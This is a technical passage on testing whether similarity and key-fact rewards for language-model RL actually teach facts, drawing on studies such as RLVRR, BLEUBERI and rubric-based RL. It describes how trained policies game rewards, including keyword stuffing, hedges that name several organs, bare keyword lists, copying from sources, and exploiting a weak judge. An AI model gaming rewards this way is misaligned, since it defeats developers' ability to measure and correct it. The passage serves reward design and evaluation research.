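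*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a real case in programming, where some tests passed faulty code. One training run looked acceptable overall because its results on held-out tasks stayed within a margin the researchers had set in advance. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks the researchers could have identified beforehand. The paper concludes that averages are the wrong level of detail for checking a reward.

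Results are worth breaking down by answer length. For word-overlap scores, the penalty for one false word is inversely proportional to the length of the answer, while the wording spread usually falls more slowly. If every word matched or failed to match independently, the spread would be inversely proportional to the square root of the length, so an answer four times as long would have half the penalty relative to the spread. If the spread didn't fall at all, the relative penalty would drop to a quarter.

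A reward's accuracy may also depend on the quality of the answers it scores. Deviyani and Diaz found that, on English-to-German translations, the metrics were least accurate on poor translations and improved almost steadily as the translations got better. If similarity rewards behave the same way, a test made from well-written rewordings will overestimate how accurately a reward scores a weak policy's answers at the start of training.

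Splitting 200 pairs by seven kinds of error and three lengths would leave fewer than ten pairs in each group, far too few. The tester should choose the important breakdowns before scoring and collect about 100 pairs for each group, which gives an interval of about ±10 points.

### What each pattern of results means

| Result | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The false fact and the harmless edit cost the same, and false near-copies beat correct rewordings | The reward mostly measures shared words, as ROUGE and BLEU do | Score facts instead of words |
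| The false fact costs more than the harmless edit in near-copies, but reworded twins are near 50% | The reward detects an error only when the surrounding text matches the reference | Reject it for training, because the policy writes in its own words |
| Reworded twins are near 100%, but crossed pairs are near 50% | The penalty is real but too small beside the wording spread | Raise the penalty or reduce the spread |
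| Twins and crossed pairs pass, but false near-copies beat correct rewordings | The reward detects errors and also favors copying | Use it if necessary, and watch for copied phrases during training |
| Most pairs tie | The scale is too coarse, or the judge misses the error | Read the judge's explanations, then try a finer scale |
| Names and numbers pass, but negations and swapped roles fail | The reward checks for words without checking how they relate | Add a check that compares whole statements |
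| All fact comparisons pass, but the unreadable version beats the light paraphrase | The reward doesn't protect the prose | Add a readability check or keep a supervised loss |

The second pattern is the easiest to mistake for a pass. A tester who writes only near-copies, which take much less work than full rewordings, would see the reward reliably penalize errors and could not tell that the penalty disappears when the wording changes.

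### Where to set the pass mark

Near-copy tests seem to have no generally accepted pass mark, and a universal one would be hard to justify. A relative penalty of 0.5 might be enough for a long training run on a policy that gets half its facts wrong. The same penalty could be useless in a short run on a policy that rarely makes mistakes, because few groups would contain a false answer to penalize. Errors are also more serious in medical advice than in film trivia.

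The closest thing to a theoretical threshold comes from Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*. They analyze GRPO with an imperfect checker that gives every answer a 1 or a 0. They define J as the share of correct answers that get a 1 minus the share of wrong answers that get a 1. The average advantage of a correct answer is then higher than that of a wrong one by:

J ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

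In Rad and colleagues' model, any J above zero eventually eliminates the wrong answers, and noise only slows this. If J is below zero, the wrong answers take over. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the reward. Its accuracy on new tasks rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

A pass mark of 50% pair accuracy is too low for a similarity reward, although the reasoning above suggests that anything higher should pass. One reason is that learning would be slow. In the worked example, if half the answers are false, the average advantages of true and false answers differ by about 0.17, compared with 2 for a perfect checker. By Rad and colleagues' equations, learning would therefore start about 12 times more slowly, and most training runs would end before it got far.

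The other reason is that their model gives every wrong answer the same chance of passing by mistake. Under a similarity reward, a false answer that happens to use the reference's phrasing gets a high score every time the policy writes it, and more training makes that answer more common.

A reasonable rule for a reward meant to teach facts, based more on judgment than on evidence, is that the 95% interval for crossed pairs should lie entirely above 50% for every important kind of error, and the relative penalty should be at least 1, which corresponds to a pair accuracy of 76%. The unreadable version should also lose to the light paraphrase in nearly all items. Failing the comparison between false near-copies and correct rewordings is a warning about copying, but it doesn't have to disqualify a reward that passes the other tests.

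The tester should write down the pass marks before scoring anything, because after seeing a score of 54%, it is easy to find a reason to accept it. It also helps to score the same items with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share. If an expensive judge does no better than ROUGE-1, it isn't worth using, whatever its pair accuracy.

### Scoring key facts instead of words

One false word in an n-word answer lowers the reward by only 1/n, so the most direct repair is to score fewer things. The developer lists K key items for each reference, and the reward is the share of them that the answer gets right. An error in one item then lowers the reward by 1/K. The diabetes answer has four key facts, so saying the disease is in the liver would lower the reward by 0.25 instead of 0.01. Unlike a claim pipeline, this reward leaves out minor statements.

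The improvement is smaller than the 25-fold increase suggests, because the wording spread also grows. Suppose a program looks for one expected word per key fact, and a correct answer uses each expected word 90% of the time. The false answer always lacks the word for the fact it gets wrong. If the misses are independent and ties count as half, the correct answer wins 85% of the time. If correct answers use each expected word only 70% of the time, they win 71% of the time. Both results are much better than 55%, and they show that a list of acceptable synonyms for each item could improve the reward as much as a better choice of items.

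This repair creates new weaknesses, so the retest needs new versions. The reward no longer penalizes errors outside the list, such as a wrong year for the first insulin treatment, and the tester should measure how many such errors it misses. An answer can contain every expected word and still be false, so the retest needs many negations and swapped roles. It should also include a version made up only of the expected words.

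### RLVRR, a repair that researchers have trained with

RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards), which Jiang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, combines key items with checks on format.

GPT-4o-mini prepares the reward before training. It reads the question and lists the key points that an answer must cover. For each point, it then picks keywords of one or two words from the reference. On average, the keywords make up about 15% of the reference. During training, a simple program finds the keywords in the policy's answer, keeps their order and any repeats, and scores each key point:

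score = length of the longest common subsequence of the two keyword lists ÷ length of the longer list

The content reward is the average score over all key points. With three references per question, each key point gets its best score from any of them. GPT-4o-mini also writes three to six short Python functions that check style, for example whether the answer has about the same length, number of paragraphs and use of bullet points as the reference. The style reward is the weighted share of these checks that the answer passes, and the final reward is the unweighted average of the content and style rewards.

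Suppose the diabetes answer has four key points. The keywords for the first are "immune system" and "destroys", and the only keyword for the second is "pancreas". The version with "liver" scores 0 on the second point, so its content reward falls from 1 to 0.75 and its final reward from 1 to 0.875. The harmless edit, which replaces "destroys" with "kills", halves the score on the first point and lowers the final reward by 0.0625. The penalty ratio is 2, compared with 1 for ROUGE. If GPT-4o-mini hadn't picked "destroys" as a keyword, the harmless edit wouldn't lower the reward.

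Counting repeated keywords can penalize correct answers. If a key point has only one keyword, and the reference uses it four times while the answer uses it five times, the score for that key point drops to 0.8.

Jiang and colleagues trained several models with GRPO on 10,000 questions. The table shows the average results for Qwen2.5-3B on five benchmarks of open-ended answers. The last four rows give results for versions of RLVRR with one part removed or changed.

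| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 |
| BLEU as the reward | 23.8 |
| Supervised, same 10,000 questions | 26.7 |
| Learned reward model | 28.8 |
| Supervised, 100,000 questions | 30.5 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 |
| RLVRR without the style reward | 28.3 |
| RLVRR with randomly chosen keywords | 27.0 |
| RLVRR without the content reward | 18.1 |
| RLVRR with keywords counted in any order | 17.8 |

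RLVRR did better than BLEU and the learned reward model, and it slightly outperformed supervised training on ten times as much data. The ranking was the same with the 7-billion-parameter model, where RLVRR scored 39.8, the reward model 37.3 and BLEU 31.6. Preparing the keywords and style checks cost about $21, and computing the reward added less than 1% to the training time.

These scores don't show how much of the improvement came from getting facts right, because the benchmarks mainly measure how well an answer follows instructions and how highly a grader, usually GPT-4.1-mini, rates it. Removing the content reward lowered the average by 13.0 points, and a content reward based on randomly chosen words (excluding very common ones) recovered 8.9 of them. Choosing the words by importance accounts for about a third of the content reward's effect, which suggests that key facts weren't the main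 source of the gain.

One printed example does involve a key fact, whether the Facebook corporation changed its name. The models trained with BLEU and with the learned reward model answered no, while the RLVRR and supervised models correctly answered yes. A single example can't establish a difference in accuracy, but a near-copy test is meant to catch this kind of error.

### Keyword stuffing

In the version reported in the last row of the results table, the content reward was the percentage of keywords that appeared anywhere in the answer. The policy learned to write extremely long answers, which contained more keywords by chance, and ended up slightly worse than with no content reward.

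The full method makes this harder, because keywords in the wrong order or with extra repeats lower the score. The formula still leaves several ways to get full marks for content without stating the fact:

- A bare list of the keywords in the right order.
- A false statement that includes the keyword, such as "the cells are in the liver, not the pancreas".
- A hedge that names several possibilities, such as "the cells in the pancreas, liver or kidneys".

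The hedge works because the program ignores every word that isn't a keyword, so naming wrong organs doesn't lower the score. It is also the most likely of the three to emerge in training, because a policy that can't identify the right organ can still include the keyword by naming every plausible organ. The style checks would probably reject a bare list because it is too short, but they test only format and would accept the other two.

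Jiang and colleagues don't report how RLVRR scores such answers. They did run the reward on the references and discarded items where both the content and style scores were below 0.7. This tests the exact copy, but it can't show whether false answers score just as well. Anyone adopting a reward like this should also test all three stuffed versions and compare their scores with that of a correct rewording that replaces one keyword with a synonym. If the stuffed versions score higher, the reward needs a further check on the answer's claims about each keyword.

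### Combining a fact check with a similarity reward

A developer can keep the similarity reward and add a separate check on the key facts. The result depends heavily on how the program combines the two. *Decomposer* (2026) explains that in a plain weighted sum, the component that varies most can dominate regardless of the weights. According to *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), two rewards that move in opposite directions can also cancel out, and dividing by the resulting tiny standard deviation magnifies noise.

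To avoid these problems, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds up the results and rescales the totals across the whole batch. This improved results on tool use, mathematics and programming. However, separate normalization can make things worse when one of the rewards measures wording. In the next example, which again uses assumed rewards, the false answer is the most similar to the reference.

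| Answer | Fact check | Similarity | Advantage from the sum | Advantage with separate normalization | Advantage with conditional reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct A | 1 | 0.30 | +0.73 | +1.02 | +1.07 |
| Correct B | 1 | 0.24 | +0.57 | +0.13 | +0.53 |
| Correct C | 1 | 0.18 | +0.42 | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| False | 0 | 0.36 | −1.72 | −0.39 | −1.60 |

Separate normalization gives similarity as much influence as the facts, although the similarity scores barely vary. Training would then penalize a correct answer more than the false one. (The figures omit rescaling across the batch, which wouldn't change the order.) Giving similarity a quarter of the weight would fix this group, as Correct C would get +0.24 and the false answer −1.40.

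But Liu and colleagues found that weights are unreliable when one goal is much easier than the other, because the model may pursue the easier one anyway. Imitating the reference's style is probably easier than learning new facts. They got better results by making the easier reward conditional on the harder one:

reward = similarity if the fact score is at least t, otherwise 0

The last column of the table uses this rule. The false answer now ranks last by a wide margin, however closely it resembles the reference. Liu and colleagues tested the approach with rewards for correctness and length, so it still needs to be tested with similarity rewards.

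The threshold t has to be strict enough to fail an answer with one wrong key fact. With four key facts, such an answer scores 0.75, so a threshold of 0.7 would let it through. But with a strict threshold, a correct answer that the fact check wrongly rejects loses its whole reward, so the retest should include many correct rewordings and report how often the check rejects them. If the check rejects every answer in a group, the policy learns nothing from that question.

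If every answer in a group passes, similarity alone decides the advantages, and GRPO's division turns small differences in wording into full-sized updates. A minimum for the denominator, like the one in *OR Else*, would limit this. The developer could also give every passing answer the same reward, but that reward wouldn't discourage broken prose or very short answers. Short answers are a common problem with factual rewards. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a factual reward for long answers that also gives credit for detail and relevance, because otherwise the policy could do well by writing very little. A retest of any conditional reward should include the unreadable version and a version cut down to the key facts.

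Every retest also needs new references. Suppose a developer tries ten variants of a repair, all with a true pair accuracy of 55%, on the same 200 pairs. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 60% by luck. The tester should set aside part of the references at the start, hide them from whoever designs the repair, and use them only for the final version.

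## Checking the verdict against what training does

BLEU fails the near-copy test because its formula penalizes a false word no more than a harmless synonym. Yet *BLEUBERI* (Chang et al., NeurIPS 2025) reports that language models improved when trained with BLEU as their only reward. Anyone who rejects a reward because of a near-copy test should understand why those models improved.

### Training on BLEU

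Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 prompts from Tulu 3, an open collection of instructions and answers. People wrote about 45% of the reference answers, and language models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. The researchers had the base model answer every prompt and kept the 5,000 prompts where its answers scored lowest on BLEU. They then trained the model once on those prompts with GRPO, sampling eight answers to each prompt and using BLEU as the reward.

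They did this with three base models. Llama-3.1-8B followed instructions too poorly to start with GRPO, so they first gave it supervised training on all 50,000 examples. The table shows average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, graded by GPT-4.1-mini. For Llama, "none" is the score after the supervised training.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
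| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, learned reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward worked almost as well as training with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. A random reward helped less, so GRPO would not have produced the same gain with just any reward. But much of the benefit seems to have come from the references themselves. Supervised training on the same references for the same number of steps (last row) did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and about equally well on Llama.

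Two people also compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter models. The first rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the reward model's in 67.5% of cases. The second did so in 52.5% and preferred the reward model's answer in the other 47.5%. Both raters were co-authors of the paper, but they hadn't seen the outputs before and didn't know which model wrote which answer. Where both had a clear preference, their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.34.

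Before any training, Chang and colleagues checked BLEU on 889 pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared. With five references per prompt, BLEU scored the users' preferred answer higher 74.2% of the time, while always choosing the longer answer matched users' preferences 65.1% of the time. The paper reports two figures for a 27-billion-parameter reward model, 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the detailed results, so BLEU was either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points. BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can look quite different.

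### Were the answers more accurate?

Chang and colleagues measured factuality with VeriScore, a claim pipeline that checks claims against evidence from the web instead of a reference. It combines the usual precision with a different kind of recall, the number of supported claims divided by the typical number of claims for the dataset, capped at 1. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, out of 100.

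| Dataset | Supervised | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The BLEU-trained model had the best score on two of the three datasets and the highest precision on all three. However, the comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so it shows that BLEU did well against other training methods, but not that training on BLEU made the model more accurate.

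VeriScore also doesn't check whether the answer is right. One question asks how old the world's oldest verified living person is. The BLEU-trained model wrongly named Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022, and wrote that she was still alive in October 2023. VeriScore rejected the claim that she was alive then, but it found support for most of the answer's 19 claims, including the claim that she is the world's oldest living person and padding such as the claim that she lived through the First World War.

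A near-copy test concerns this kind of error. *BLEUBERI* provides good evidence that BLEU can improve answers overall, but much weaker evidence that it teaches key facts.

### Four possible explanations

*Wrong answers differ from the reference in many words.* A model that mistakes type 1 diabetes for a liver disease might also describe jaundice, and each wrong detail would lose it another match. In the earlier ROUGE-1 example, the correct answer beat one with a single false word 55% of the time. If the false answer missed ten matching words instead of one, the correct answer would win about 88% of the time. This seems to me the most plausible explanation, but *BLEUBERI* doesn't test it. A test would require labeling the policy's own answers as right or wrong and comparing their BLEU scores.

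*Base models are stronger now.* The 2017 summarizer learned to write only from news highlights, while Qwen2.5 could already write fluently. The two Qwen models offer a partial test, since training on BLEU raised the larger one's average by 10.3 points and the smaller one's by 3.7. But a modern base model isn't enough on its own, because grades fell when Li and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen2.5 models on ROUGE-L.

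*The references are better.* Chang and colleagues tested this directly by training Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 hardest prompts with references from different sources.

| Source of the references | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 originals | 45.3 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

The source of the references clearly matters, but a stronger model doesn't necessarily write better ones. The small Llama model's references worked almost as well as Claude's, while Gemini's left the policy's performance roughly unchanged. Length likely contributed to Gemini's result. Its references averaged about 670 tokens, but training capped the policy's answers at 512, so BLEU's brevity penalty would have lowered many scores regardless of content.

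The choice of prompts mattered just as much. With the original references, training on the 1,000 hardest prompts gave 45.3, on random prompts 40.7, and on the easiest prompts 33.4, slightly below the untrained model. The easiest prompts are those where the policy's answers already resemble the references. Their low score fits the near-copy arithmetic, because most of the remaining differences in BLEU come from wording when an answer is close to the reference. The model may also have had less to learn from the easy prompts.

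Training was short. The main run took 1,250 steps, and the run on the 1,000 hardest prompts scored just as well after about 250. Chang and colleagues didn't report a much longer run, so we don't know whether the gains would last. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model was rewarded for writing critiques that resembled human ones. When the reward measured only recall, the model wrote far too many critiques. A balanced F1 reward worked better at first, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its final judgments got worse.

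### When a policy does write near-copies

The first explanation fails if the policy can reproduce the reference. It could do so by recalling text memorized in earlier training, copying from a source text in the prompt, or finding the reference with a search tool.

Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) showed in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* that memory is a real possibility. They gave a model the beginning of a text and used GRPO to reward continuations that shared words with the real ending. The reward also accepted matches with decoy endings, to limit how much the model could learn from the reward itself. The table shows how many of the real ending's sequences of three or more words appeared in an average continuation.

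| Text the model had seen | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 reasoning, from fine-tuning | 22.3% | 47.7% |
| WildChat conversations, from fine-tuning | 24.0% | 40.4% |
| Book passages, from pretraining | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The model reproduced text from fine-tuning much more readily than text from pretraining. Even 47.7% is well short of a near-copy, and the model had the beginning of each text to help it. Still, a tester should find out whether the policy has already trained on the references. In *BLEUBERI*, the Llama model had already trained on them, because its first supervised stage covered the whole pool of 50,000 examples. The paper doesn't report how much the model copied.

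Copying from source text can happen quickly. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages, with a reward equal to the share of sentences that a checker found supported by those passages. They counted a word as copied if it was part of a long enough verbatim match with the passages, and also measured how often the expected short answers appeared in the text.

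| Training | Reward | Copied words | Answer length | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 words | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Plain GRPO nearly doubled the copying and made the answers much less useful. The drift penalty kept copying near its original level but more than doubled refusals, and the copying penalty made the model refuse most questions. The reward measured how well the passages supported the answers, not how similar the answers were to a reference. But if someone wrote the references from the same passages, a similarity reward would probably encourage copying too.

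Copied sentences are often true. In human-labeled answers from another dataset, Pham and colleagues found that 1.9% of copied sentences lacked support, compared with 12.2% of sentences the models wrote themselves. False near-copies are more likely when a model misremembers a detail or copies a passage about a similar drug, person or year.

Some methods also add the reference to each group of sampled answers. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) tried this with BLEU as the reward. Adding the reference improved speech translation but made spoken question answering worse.

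Search is the easiest route to check. If the policy will have a search tool during training, the tester can search for a distinctive sentence from each of 50 references and count how many of the references appear in the results. If the policy can obtain the references by any of these routes, a reward that prefers false near-copies to correct rewordings should fail the test, not just receive a warning.

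### Best-of-N with a fact checker

Best-of-N sampling is the easiest way to see how a reward scores the policy's real mistakes. The tester samples 256 answers to each of 100 new questions, scores them all with the reward, and selects the highest-scoring answer among the first 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. A fact checker not used in the reward then decides whether each selected answer gets the key fact right, which takes only 500 checks.

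Checking all 25,600 answers gives a smoother curve, because the tester can average over every possible subset. With M answers sorted from lowest to highest reward, the answer in position i is the best of N randomly chosen answers with this probability:

C(i − 1, N − 1) ÷ C(M, N)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expected accuracy at N is the sum of these probabilities over the correct answers. In the earlier bread example, the four answers, from lowest to highest reward, were correct, false, correct and correct, so the expected accuracy is 75% at N = 1 and 83% at N = 2. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) averages this way over 8,192 answers per prompt and plots the gains in both the reward and an independent quality measure against N.

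The near-copy results give a prediction to compare with the curve. Suppose half of the policy's answers are correct and scores are normally distributed. If an error lowers the score only as much as one false word does in the ROUGE-1 example, a relative penalty of 0.17, the best of 100 answers will be correct about 60% of the time. With a relative penalty of 1, that rises to about 94%. A curve that rises much faster than predicted suggests that the policy's real errors change more than one word, so the curve would help test the first explanation for BLEU's success.

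The tester should keep raising N even if accuracy improves at first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the exact effect of selection in a toy model for every N up to 4,096. With one faulty reward, true quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls toward 0.10. With another, it falls from the start. Optimizing the toy model directly produces the same two patterns, although quality falls less with the first reward.

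Best-of-N and training both amplify whatever is overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). But best-of-N can't show how fast a policy will learn. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward ranking every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, even though a less accurate reward can sometimes train a policy better. Best-of-N also can't select a kind of answer that the untrained policy never writes, such as a long copied passage that becomes likely only after many updates.

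### A short training run

A reward that does well in best-of-N selection should go through a short training run before a full one. The tester saves the policy about every 25 steps and has each saved version answer the same 300 held-out questions.

| Measure | How to get it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Key-fact accuracy | The independent fact checker labels answers as right, wrong or missing the fact | Accuracy stalls or falls while the reward rises |
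| Length and refusals | Count words and answers that decline the question | The policy makes fewer errors only because it says less |
| Readability | People compare old and new answers without knowing which is which | They prefer the old answers |
| Longest copied span | Find the longest unbroken run of words shared with the reference or source text | It grows well beyond the untrained policy's level |

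The length of the longest copied span clearly separates near-copies from rewordings. In the diabetes answers, the version with "liver" shares a run of 89 words with the reference, while the full rewording shares at most six, "first treated a patient with insulin". Some shared phrases are unavoidable, so the tester should check whether the spans grow during training instead of setting a fixed limit. If they grow, the near-copy results become more relevant to the policy's current answers.

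A repetition score is a useful addition to human ratings. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training a 4-billion-parameter model on scores from a list of criteria raised repetition from 11.5 to 13.6. But one story from a model trained this way had a string of meaningless symbols in the middle of a sentence. A repetition score wouldn't detect that, so someone should also read a few dozen answers from each stage.

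The run needs two comparisons, both of which Chang and colleagues included. A GRPO run with a random reward shows how much the model changes without useful feedback. The second comparison is supervised training on the same references for the same number of steps. If supervised training works equally well, the similarity reward may not be worth using.

### Choosing independent judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show the value of an independent judge most clearly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with a rubric, or list of criteria for a good answer. One language model checked answers against the criteria during training. Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) later checked the same answers against the same criteria.

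The researchers compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three independent judges rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

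With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after real improvement had stopped. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A 100-step trial would have missed this decline. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training.

Many of the weak judge's (GPT-4o-mini's) mistakes would matter in a near-copy test. It sometimes accepted a related but different concept, or gave credit because the answer was on the right topic. The most common mistake across both judges, about a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

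Using different models as judges wasn't enough, because the rubric was also flawed. For the medical policy trained with the strong judge, the three independent judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. A reward based on a list of key facts could have the same imbalance.

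A tester should therefore use at least two evaluations, one that checks for the key facts and one that judges the whole answer without seeing the reference or the reward's criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends a stronger judge from a different model family than the training judge, and tracks the gap between their scores every 20 steps. People should also check a sample, since even the panel members used by Mahmoud and colleagues were language models that might share some faults.

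### When the test and the training run disagree

A reward may fail the near-copy test but still improve key-fact accuracy in the trial. Using that reward for a run of about the same length could be reasonable, provided that copying stays low and the comparison with supervised training shows the run is worthwhile. The tester should keep measuring accuracy and stop when it falls, because a short trial gives little evidence about what happens later.

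If a reward passes the near-copy test but accuracy falls in the trial, the developer shouldn't use it for a full run. The developer should instead collect false answers that earned high rewards and look for what they have in common. These answers might hedge between several names, for example, or hide the error among correct but irrelevant claims. The tester can then write new test versions with the same fault, which the next reward has to pass before anyone trains on it.
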